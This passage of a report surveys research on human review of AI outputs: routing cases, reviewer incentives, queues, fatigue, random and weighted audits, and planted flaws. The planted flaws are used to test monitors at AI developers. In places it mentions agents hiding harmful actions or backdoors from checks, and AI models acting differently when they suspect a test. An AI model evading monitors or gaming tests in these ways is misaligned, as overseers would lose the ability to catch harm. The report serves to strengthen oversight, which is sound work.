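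The result doesn't show that reviewers are becoming unnecessary everywhere. Lay people checking Wikipedia facts have little knowledge that a model with a search engine lacks. But on the research proposals in *TASTE*, experienced researchers led the best model by an estimated 17 points, so a curve for those experts might favour people on most cases.

The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, so it would rarely send people an action with a small chance of serious harm, even when a review would be worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues allow for other goals if an organisation can measure them and the results still depend only on x. For rare harms, the organisation would need enough known examples to estimate how often reviewers miss them at each level of x. It would also need x to stay calibrated when an agent is trying to deceive the check, which is doubtful.

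An organisation with suitable labels could estimate its own curve by showing reviewers calibrated estimates on a sample of cases, including some where the AI is confident. After changing models, it could start with the old curve and have people review a small new sample to check whether the curve still holds.

### The same question with radiologists

Professional reviewers have more knowledge than lay fact-checkers, but they can still use AI badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference label came from the average assessment of five chest specialists.

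The AI, an academic model from 2019, saw only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

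Part of the problem was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the researchers' model, the correct weight for the information from each source is 1. The radiologists gave the AI's information 0.26 and their own 0.88. The lay fact-checkers, in a similar calculation, gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, training that helps one group might do little for the other.

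The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both their judgment and the prediction were based on the same X-ray. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues analysed in theory. When the AI put the chance of a condition at between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates when they should have lowered them. Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes be more useful if it used information the person didn't already have.

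The researchers then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should decide each case. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would work with the AI far more often.

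In both experiments, the AI should decide the cases it is confident about, and people can decide most of the rest without its help. The reason for leaving people unassisted is stronger in radiology, where the AI's uncertain predictions made them less accurate, than in fact-checking, where its estimates made almost no difference. The radiology result also suggests that, as AI improves, people may remain useful in cases where they have information the AI lacks. A hospital could reduce people's advantage by giving the AI the clinical history too.

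### Paying people to stay alert

Better checks create another difficulty, because a reviewer who rarely finds an error has little reason to keep looking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes their model.

A worker receives the AI's answer and can either accept it or check it. The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore right with probability

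1 − p(1 − q(e)).

The employer can't observe effort, so it pays R dollars for each correct answer. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and effort e catches an error with probability q(e) = e and costs the worker c(e) = e²/2 dollars. Effort raises the worker's expected pay by Rpe, so the worker's best choice is e = Rp. To have half of the AI's errors caught, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p. That is $5 per correct answer if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort costs the worker only 12.5 cents, and nearly all of the pay is for answers that would have been right without checking.

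Yin and colleagues proved that, for a worker who cares only about average pay, any such simple scheme costs at least an amount proportional to 1/p. More complex schemes based on accuracy, such as bonuses for a high overall score, may cost less, but their cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer. The model doesn't allow negative pay, so the employer can't fix this by fining workers for missed errors. It also leaves out professional pride and the fear of being blamed for a disaster, which may keep some reviewers attentive for less pay.

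Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment projects. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker slacks off, which raises the pay needed to encourage diligence. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to respond by delaying the use of better AI, accepting its occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

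Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of the AI's answers, ρ, and pay the worker a bonus, b, for correcting each one. In the example above, the worker then chooses e = ρb, however accurate the AI normally is. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a $10 bonus, the worker again catches half the errors, and the bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per case. The employer can alter the AI's answers or reuse mistakes that people have already corrected. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or workers may learn to spot the tests and ignore everything else.

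Selective automation also reduces the problem, which depends on how often the AI is wrong on the cases people see. If a router sends people cases on which the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the payment in the example falls to about $1.67 per correct answer, even if the AI is wrong only 1% of the time overall. Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers keeps them from simply accepting it, although they might consult an AI tool of their own.

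The incentive problem remains when people check the AI's confident verdicts. Errors are rarest among these verdicts, but any harmful action that an agent has hidden from the check will be among them. A reviewer might read hundreds without finding an error, so finding planted errors may be the only regular reward for reading carefully.

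## Limited reviewers, queues and fatigue

In the earlier example of an agent's 10,000 actions, only about one flag in twelve was real. When harm is rarer and there are more actions, false alarms can also take up more time than reviewers have. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a check catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers receive 10,094 flags, of which 95 are real, or about one in 106. A team that can review 100 flags a day would need 101 working days to review them all.

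The organisation could run a second automated filter on the flagged actions. If the filter keeps 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, both the workload and the number of missed harms change:

| | Flags people receive | Real alarms among them | Share that are real | Harmful actions people never see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% | 5 |
| Check and filter | about 1,085 | about 85 | 7.9% | about 15 |

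The filter cuts reading by 89% but nearly triples the number of harmful actions that never reach a person. Whether it is worth using depends on how much people can read. Suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful actions among the flags they read. A team with time for every flag catches about 67 harmful actions without the filter and 60 with it. If the team has time for only 1,085 flags, it still catches 60 with the filter, but only about 7 if it picks flags at random from the unfiltered set.

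The filter may work less well than this if it resembles the check. The false alarms it has to clear are harmless actions that one model has already flagged as harmful, and models tend to make the same errors. If the filter passed on half of the false alarms to people, they would receive about 5,085 flags, and only one in 60 of them would point to a harmful action.

A more sensitive check also adds more false alarms to the queue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. When the screening model wrongly flagged 5% of the honest applications, about 11% of its alerts were real fraud. When it wrongly flagged 15%, the share of alerts that were real fraud fell to about 6%.

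### How delays grow

A team with enough capacity on average still builds up a backlog, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day. The team can complete an average of μ a day, takes cases in order of arrival, and needs a randomly varying time for each. The average delay between a case's arrival and its verdict is

1 / (μ − λ) days.

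The table shows what this means for a team that can handle 100 cases a day.

| Arrivals per day | Average delay | Cases waiting or under review | Total delay added by one more daily case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 | 0.04 days |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 | 1 day |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 | 4 days |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 | 100 days |

The third column follows from Little's law, by which the average number of cases in a queue equals the arrival rate times the average delay. If arrivals exceed capacity, the delay keeps growing. At 110 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by 10 cases every day until the organisation adds reviewers or sends them fewer cases.

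The last column gives the rate at which total delay rises with arrivals, μ / (μ − λ)². It is larger than the average delay because an extra case also holds up the cases behind it. At 90 arrivals a day, an extra case waits a tenth of a day but adds about a day to the total delay. At 99 arrivals a day, it adds about 100 days.

The cost of a review in the expected-gain rule should therefore rise with the backlog. In the earlier example, a wrong verdict cost $50 and a review $4, so people had to be more than 8 percentage points more accurate than the check to justify a review. Suppose each day of delay also costs 10 cents per case. At 90 arrivals a day, a review costs $4.10 and the required lead is 8.2 points. At 99 arrivals, a review costs $14 and the required lead is 28 points, so a case worth reviewing at 90 arrivals may no longer be worth reviewing.

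### Rules that respond to the backlog

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, turn this idea into an algorithm for social media posts. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

For each post, the algorithm needs to know its type (text or video, say), how long people will keep viewing it, how harmful posts of that type tend to be, and how many of them are already waiting for review. It makes a provisional decision to keep or remove the post, then sends the post to people if

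β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the expected loss per period if the provisional decision stands, ℓ is the number of periods for which people view the post, and Q is the number of posts of the same type in the queue. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest viewing time.

Suppose text posts and videos are each viewed for 800 periods, so β is 1/40. If a provisional decision on a text post has an expected loss of 0.5 per period, the algorithm sends text posts to reviewers as long as no more than 10 text posts are waiting. If the expected loss for a video is 0.1 per period, it sends videos only while no more than 2 videos are waiting. Whenever a reviewer becomes free, the algorithm picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

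Lykouris and Weng compare the resulting losses with those of an idealised system that has the same review capacity but no random delays. They prove that the average extra loss grows no faster than the square root of the longest viewing time, so if that time is 100 times as long, the bound is about 10 times as large. The extra loss can grow in direct proportion to the viewing time if software works alone, people review everything, or the system uses any fixed cut-off.

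An algorithm that has to learn how harmful each type of post is may never get data on some types. In one of the paper's examples, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. The queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers never get to a video. The algorithm has no data on videos and keeps them all on the platform. The remedy is a separate queue that holds one post of a type the algorithm can't yet classify confidently. Reviewers take that post first.

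The researchers tested the basic algorithm only in simulations. In one, the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, and people could review about 0.38 posts per period while 0.6 arrived. The algorithm's extra loss stayed close to zero, while a policy that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual length of the queue had a much higher extra loss.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The system observes how far the model's repeated answers agree and how many questions are waiting. Let h be the model's accuracy at a given level of agreement, W the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) the cost of sending the experts one more question when b are already waiting. The best rule is to send the question if

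W(1 − h) > M(b).

M(b) covers both the experts' time and the extra delay for later questions. The main tests assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to an expert's answer, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. The experts could answer a question in only 35% of rounds. Without a penalty for delay, it would be worth sending an expert any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With the penalty, the paper's formula puts this threshold at about 69% at most when no questions are waiting, and the threshold falls as the queue grows.

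The model's accuracy is unknown at the start. The system can estimate it only from questions it sends to the experts, whose answers arrive late. If the system used raw averages, a few lucky answers could make it stop sending the experts questions at that level of agreement, and it would then get no new data to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, so the system sends the experts more questions until it has enough evidence.

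With K levels of agreement, the total cost over T rounds exceeds that of the best policy for someone who knew the true accuracies. This excess is the cost of learning, and it grows roughly as √(KT) in the worst case, but only as log T if none of the accuracies is very close to the bar. The cost of learning per question therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and a set of medical exam questions, with answers from small Qwen models and a simulated queue. On the mathematics problems, agreement was a fairly good guide to accuracy, and a rule that treated it as the probability of a right answer did about as well as the main learning algorithm. Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on the medical questions, where even unanimous answers from the larger model were right only 79% of the time. On those questions, the extra loss from treating agreement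 as a probability was 20 to 65 times that of the best learning method.

Both papers assume that human reviewers are always right. An organisation whose reviewers make mistakes would have to replace the full cost of the software's errors in these rules with the expected gain from a review.

### Limits for individual reviewers

Rules based on a single queue also treat reviewers as interchangeable, but real reviewers differ in skills and hours. Alves and colleagues give each fraud analyst a quota for a batch of cases, such as a day's work. Their software estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case, and a solver then assigns the whole batch at once.

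Assigning a batch of cases together, rather than one at a time as they arrive, can make review much more accurate. Suppose a senior and a junior analyst have time for one case each. On case A, the senior analyst is right 95% of the time and the junior analyst 90%. On case B, the figures are 90% and 60%. If case A arrives first and goes to the senior analyst, the junior analyst has to take case B, and the expected number of correct verdicts is 1.55. Giving case A to the junior analyst and case B to the senior analyst raises it to 1.80.

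The method needs the cost of each kind of error and, for each past case, the correct label and only one analyst's verdict, which is what most organisations have on file. Quotas can change from day to day without retraining. In theory, the accuracy estimates approach the true values as the data grow. The solver may not find the best assignment, because the time it needs rises steeply with the number of cases, but Alves and colleagues saw no significant benefit from running it for more than 60 seconds.

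The researchers tested the method on alerts from the synthetic bank applications, using teams of nine simulated analysts with about 2,900 past verdicts each. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The software also had a quota, about as large as each analyst's, so the test measured how well the method distributed cases, not how many cases people should handle.

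Wu and colleagues instead assign cases one at a time, with a penalty for anyone who exceeds their share. A faster-growing penalty keeps workloads closer to the targets but weakens the guarantee on accuracy. In a test with two software agents and records from a bank's marketing campaign, assigning cases in batches of 100 led to slightly fewer errors than assigning each one immediately. Errors increased again with very large batches, because the software had to wait too long to learn from the results. Batching also delays every case, which may be unacceptable for an agent that needs permission to continue.

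### Measured declines in attention

The algorithms so far treat a person's hundredth review of the day as if it were as good as the first. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, cited by Mou and colleagues, specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Lower specificity means more false alarms, so tired reviewers don't necessarily approve everything. Mou and colleagues also cite a study in which trainee radiologists' performance fell over each working day and partly recovered after a midday break, though less so towards the end of the week.

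Mou and colleagues also studied people who labelled simple photographs of animals and vehicles. Nine of them passed the attention checks but became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session. The researchers chose these nine because their accuracy fell, so the result doesn't show how common such declines are. Some of the drops may also be partly due to chance, because each person labelled only about 200 photographs.

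People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. The participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

If reviewers of AI actions behaved like the participants in that experiment, a second filter would look more attractive than it did in the first calculation. The filter raised the share of flags that were real from 0.9% to 7.9%, and these rates are close to two of the experiment's conditions. A team that missed 30% of the real alarms without the filter would catch about 67 harmful actions. If it missed only 16% with the filter, it would catch about 72, even though the filter had discarded ten real alarms. The filter would then help even a team with time to read everything. But finding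 tools in pictures is quite different from reading an agent's actions, and only a test with real reviewers could show whether the same effect occurs.

The evidence on repeated approval prompts is weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI agents and describes "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving an agent's requests but stop paying close attention to them. Some of the evidence comes from users' own accounts, including complaints that the work is stultifying. These accounts make the problem credible but can't show how many harmful actions people approve as a result.

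Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts among experienced developers, such as assuming that a coding agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They worry that people who delegate a task for long enough lose the skill to judge it. If so, even a well-rested reviewer could judge the work poorly. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and giving them regular work that keeps up their skills.

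### When more review makes things worse

If each review makes a person slightly worse at the others, a review has a cost even when nobody is waiting. Suppose a reviewer catches a share r of the harmful cases in a day's work, which contains D harmful cases. Adding another case with a probability p of being harmful gains rp correct alarms on average. If the extra work lowers r by an amount s, it also loses about sD. The extra review helps only if

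p > sD / r.

For example, suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful cases, a day's work contains 10 of them, and each additional case they read lowers the catch rate by 0.1 percentage points. The reviewer should then skip any case with less than a 1.25% chance of being harmful, because reading it would reduce the total number of harmful cases caught.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect for AI coding agents. The simulation used 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files, which Turan labelled by hand. Two-thirds were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A mixture of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage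 points, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More review helped at first, because the software was letting dangerous actions through. Beyond the best share, the reviewer's growing fatigue outweighed the benefit of extra reviews. Turan says this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. If reliability fell more slowly, or recovered after a break, the best share could well be 100%. The best shares in the table are also high because the set contained so many dangerous actions, so they don't carry over to ordinary work, where harm is rare.

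If reviewers become less accurate as their workload grows, anyone who can trigger many reviews could wear them down on purpose, so it makes sense to limit how many reviews a single source can trigger.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* uses a more elaborate curve, in which people's accuracy rises as they warm up and then declines. For one set of images, the simulated expert's accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100%, and eventually fell to 40% to 50%. Only cases that the expert handled counted as work, and the expert recovered only between sessions. The software learned by trial and error when to use the expert. On four image datasets, it was generally more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, whatever share of the images the expert handled.

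Those results also depend on the assumed curves. The simulated expert's mistakes were unrelated to image difficulty, whereas a tired person might still handle easy cases well. When the expert tires, the software makes more decisions itself, but holding a potentially harmful action for a fresh reviewer could be much safer.

### Reviewers whose skill drifts

People's accuracy can also improve with practice, or drop for reasons other than fatigue. Mou and colleagues avoid assuming a particular fatigue curve. Their software takes into account the current case, whether the person was right on the last case with a known answer, and a running memory of earlier cases. During training, it also learns how accuracy usually changes over a session.

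They tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Compared with a method that ignored time, it raised the whole system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers instead, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The paper offers no guarantee for people who change in unexpected ways.

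Most of the benefit came from knowing how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session. The software lost at most 0.36 points when it received no feedback on the person's answers. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each position in the session and no memory of past answers, did about as well. For reviewers whose accuracy follows a regular pattern, a fixed schedule that sends fewer cases late in a shift may therefore be nearly as good as constant monitoring. Feedback mattered more when a simulated expert suddenly became less accurate than in training, but it still added only about 0.6 points in the reported example.

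A system that stops sending cases to a struggling reviewer also stops getting data on that reviewer's performance, so it can't detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest sending these reviewers an occasional case to check whether they have improved.

For rare harms, it takes a long time to notice that a reviewer is getting worse. Someone who reads 100 flags a day, of which 0.9% are real, sees about one real alarm a day. After 40 working days, an estimate of the share of real alarms this reviewer catches would still typically be off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and the organisation may not yet know which alarms were real. Planting five known test cases a day would provide as many measurements in about eight days. It would also make bad cases less rare, which might itself help reviewers notice them. But the records could be used to monitor individual workers, and Mou and colleagues recommend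 using them only to decide which cases a person should receive.

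## Estimating errors among cases nobody reviewed

Because reviewers' time is scarce, most routing rules send people only the cases that a check flags or marks as uncertain. Nobody finds out whether the check's other verdicts were right. For example, a company that reviewed only the 280 uncertain Gemini sentences would have missed about 125 of the check's errors. Jain and colleagues could count those errors only because they had labels for every sentence.

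Retraining only on records of reviewed cases can make the gaps in a check's coverage permanent. Suppose a check flags agents that delete files but passes agents that copy customer data to an outside server. Reviewers who see only flagged actions will label many deletions but no copying. A new check or routing rule trained on those labels will have no examples of copying to learn from, and it will still score well if the company tests it on the same kind of records.

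Saketos and colleagues measured how much this can harm a system that learns its model's accuracy only from the questions it sends to experts. They ran the system 100 times on 100,000 mathematics problems, counting each wrong answer as a loss of 1. When it relied on raw averages of past results, it lost between 11 and 10,658 more than the best policy. Runs that sent fewer questions to experts tended to have larger losses. The average excess loss was 1,141, compared with 115 for a version that used deliberately low estimates of the model's accuracy.

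### What a random audit can show

The simplest remedy is an audit sample, a set of cases that a team picks for review by a known random procedure in order to estimate error rates. Suppose a share p of the outputs that a check passes are harmful. The chance that n randomly chosen passed outputs include none of these misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time is the solution of

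(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If auditors find no misses in 3,000 cases, they can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of passed outputs are harmful.

A clean audit of 3,000 cases isn't reassuring if only one case in 10,000 is harmful. The sample would contain 3,000 × 0.0001 = 0.3 harmful cases on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. A check that passed every harmful case would therefore get a clean audit about three times out of four. An audit would need 300,000 cases to include 30 harmful ones on average. Reading them would take about 12,000 hours at the pace at which people rated the Gemini sentences.

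Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 70% of misses, the bound of 0.1% rises to about 0.14%. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless cases harmful, an audit of 3,000 will produce about 30 false findings, compared with an average of 0.3 real ones, so a more expert reviewer has to check every reported miss.

Random audits work much better for common errors than for rare ones. With 400 reviews, a team can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points. A random sample can also reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought of, since the selection doesn't depend on the check's score or anyone's guess about where errors occur.

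### Auditing some cases more often

A team that has some idea where misses are likely can audit those cases more often, provided that it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose a check has passed 100,000 actions by an agent, and the team considers 5,000 of them risky because the agent changed permissions or sent data to another company.

| | Risky actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
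| Actions the check passed | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Actions audited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an audit | 1 in 5 | 1 in 95 |
| Misses found | 40 | 1 |
| Weight of each miss | 5 | 95 |
| Estimated misses | 200 | 95 |

The estimate is 295 misses, or about 0.3% of the passed actions. Simply dividing the 41 misses by the 2,000 audits would give 2.05%, seven times too much, because the sample contains far more than its share of risky actions. The general rule, known as inverse-probability weighting, is

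estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the misses found,

where πᵢ is the chance that case i had of being in the audit. A miss with a one-in-five chance counts as 5 when it is in the sample and as 0 when it isn't, so on average it counts once.

In this example, the estimate would typically be off by about 100 misses, compared with 120 for a plain random sample of 2,000. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the single miss among the other actions. The estimate would have been 200 if the auditors had found no misses there, and 390 if they had found two. A team that very rarely audits confident verdicts will get estimates that depend heavily on a few cases. If it never audits them, weighting can't help, because those cases can't appear in the sample.

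### Correcting the check's own average

An audit can also make use of the check's verdicts on all the cases that people don't read. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the software's average verdict and correct it by its average error on a sample that people have labelled:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

The first sum covers the N cases without human labels, and the second covers the n cases with them. f is the software's verdict (1 for bad and 0 for good), and Y is the human label. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

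Suppose a check marks 6.0% of 100,000 answers as false. People label another 1,000 answers, chosen at random, and find that 80 are false. The check marked 50 of those 80 as false, along with 8 true answers, for a total of 58. Its average error is (58 − 80)/1,000, or −2.2 percentage points. Subtracting that error from 6.0% gives a corrected estimate of 8.2%.

The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N),

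which comes to ±1.2 points here. The human labels alone would give 8.0% ± 1.7 points, and the team would need about 1,900 of them to reach ±1.2. The method needs no assumption about how good the software is, only that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. But if the software is poor, its errors can vary more than the labels do, and the interval can then be wider than one from the labels alone. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a later version, PPI++, that reduces the weight on the software's predictions to avoid this.

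The correction doesn't solve the problem of rare harm. If one case in 10,000 is harmful and the check passes every harmful case, a labelled sample of 3,000 cases will usually contain none of the harmful cases, so the correction for misses will be zero.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also let the software influence which cases people label. The chance of labelling a case, π, is proportional to how wrong the software expects to be, and the estimate becomes

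(1/N) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) × ξᵢ/π(Xᵢ)],

where ξ is 1 if people label the case and 0 if they don't. In tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, this could save over 80% of the labels that classical methods needed.

The savings depend on the software being right when it is confident. Each case adds to the variance in proportion to (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1). When a verdict is wrong, reducing its chance of a label from 50% to 1% raises the second factor from 1 to 99. Confident mistakes therefore make the estimate unstable, and they are the ones an audit most needs to find. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) guards against this instability by mixing the targeted sampling with uniform random sampling.

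A simpler design may do nearly as well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on three sets of human preferences between AI responses and on answers from 19 question-answering systems. The baseline sorted the cases into ten bins by the software's score, had people label the same fraction of each bin, and averaged the labels, weighting each bin by its size. In the main tests, the best fixed correction of the kind described above reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bins had already used most of the information in the scores.

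Labelling more cases in some bins than in others helped in some datasets and did harm in others, where people's judgements varied a lot within bins that had high software confidence scores. An adapted version of the robust method was more accurate than uniform sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but more accurate than the ten-bin baseline for only four. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the baseline. However, they were estimating average quality, and a team looking for rare failures has more reason to sample unevenly.

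Auditing a running system raises further problems. One version of Zrnic and Candès's method handles cases as they arrive, and *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) points out that a team using it can't go back to label a case it skipped. Companies that keep full logs can mostly avoid this problem. It is harder to stop managers from checking the results every week and ending the audit when they like the answer, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid however often someone checks.

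### Planted test cases

When harm is too rare for random sampling, a team can plant harmful cases and count how many get through. Yin and colleagues proposed planting errors as a way to pay reviewers for effort, but the same method can also measure the whole system. Suppose a team hides 200 flaws, such as backdoors, in an agent's code changes. The check flags 160 of them, a second filter passes 120 of those on to people, and the reviewers recognise 84.

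share caught = 80% × 75% × 70% = 42%

Each stage looks fairly good by itself, but 58% of the 200 flaws (plus or minus about 7 percentage points) got past both the software and the people. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, a random audit would need two million cases to include about 200 harmful ones.

The result can also help estimate how many real flaws go unnoticed. If the system caught 21 real flaws during the test, and that was 42% of them, there were about 50 in total and it missed about 29. This works only if real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. An agent trying to avoid detection may well hide its work better than the testers did, and testers can't plant a kind of failure they haven't imagined.

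*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes such tests for AI developers. The November report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends that a US government standards centre set rules for what developers disclose about AI systems that do AI research. One candidate measure is the share of flaws, planted across all of these systems' activity, that both the automated monitors and people miss.

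Apollo has planted failures in agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. Anthropic reported that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Until someone tests the reviewers, outsiders can't tell how much protection they provide.

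Other industries already use planted cases. In US airports, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the operators notice them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government, reported in 2016 that individual airports had not sent some of their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration also has people try to carry guns and simulated bombs through checkpoints. According to the trade publication HSToday, GAO observed 26 of these covert tests and found that the testing had improved, but a new process for fixing the weaknesses it exposed had not fully worked.

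US clinical laboratories have to analyse test samples whose correct results only the testers know. The laboratories usually know which samples are tests, though, and can take extra care with them. When testers disguised such samples as ordinary patient specimens, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently than on the open tests. Seven passed the open tests but scored below the 80% pass mark on the disguised samples. Even so, most of the differences between open and disguised results were too small to matter for patients.

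Reviewers of AI outputs may behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably overstate real detection because both people and AI models do this. A team can check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which cases they took for tests, then comparing catch rates for the tests they suspected and those they didn't. The team also needs a reliable way to remove any missed test flaws before they do damage.

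### How many evaluations justify automation

Before an organisation stops reviewing some of its AI outputs, it needs evidence that few of those outputs are wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, work out how many expert evaluations this takes. In their setting, one model answers a question and a second model scores the answer and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer, up to ten times in the experiments. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If an answer reaches the minimum score within that many rounds, it is released without human review; otherwise, an expert handles the question.

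The organisation picks a tolerated error rate, α, and a tolerated chance of approving a bad rule, δ. The method guarantees that

P(error rate among released answers ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Experts judge a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release. The method then calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α, and approves the rule only if that probability is very small. The standard is stricter when there are many candidate rules, because one of them might look good by luck. The method then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it approves none, experts handle everything.

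In the main experiment, α was 5%, δ was 10% and there were 30 candidate rules. By the paper's formula, 88 answers are enough to approve a ten-round rule if all are correct. If two are wrong, about 165 answers are needed.

The number of evaluations needed depends mainly on the margin Δ between the tolerated error rate and the rule's true one. With the other settings fixed, it grows in proportion to

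(log(1/δ) + log(1/η)) / Δ²,

where η is the chance of failing to reach a chosen level of automation. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the work. Cho and Sun proved that no other procedure can improve on this rate, even if it runs the AI as often as it likes and chooses which answers experts see. Two AI systems can produce identical answers and scores while one has an error rate just below the limit and the other just above it, and only expert judgements can tell them apart.

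They tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. The model's first answers were right 53.6% of the time and its tenth answers 88.7%, so releasing everything would have broken the 5% limit. The table compares the method's results, averaged over 30 repetitions, with those of simple rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Rule | Answers released | Errors among them |
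|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Method with 1,000 evaluations | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Method with 3,000 evaluations | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Method with 5,000 evaluations | 24.2% | 1.2% |

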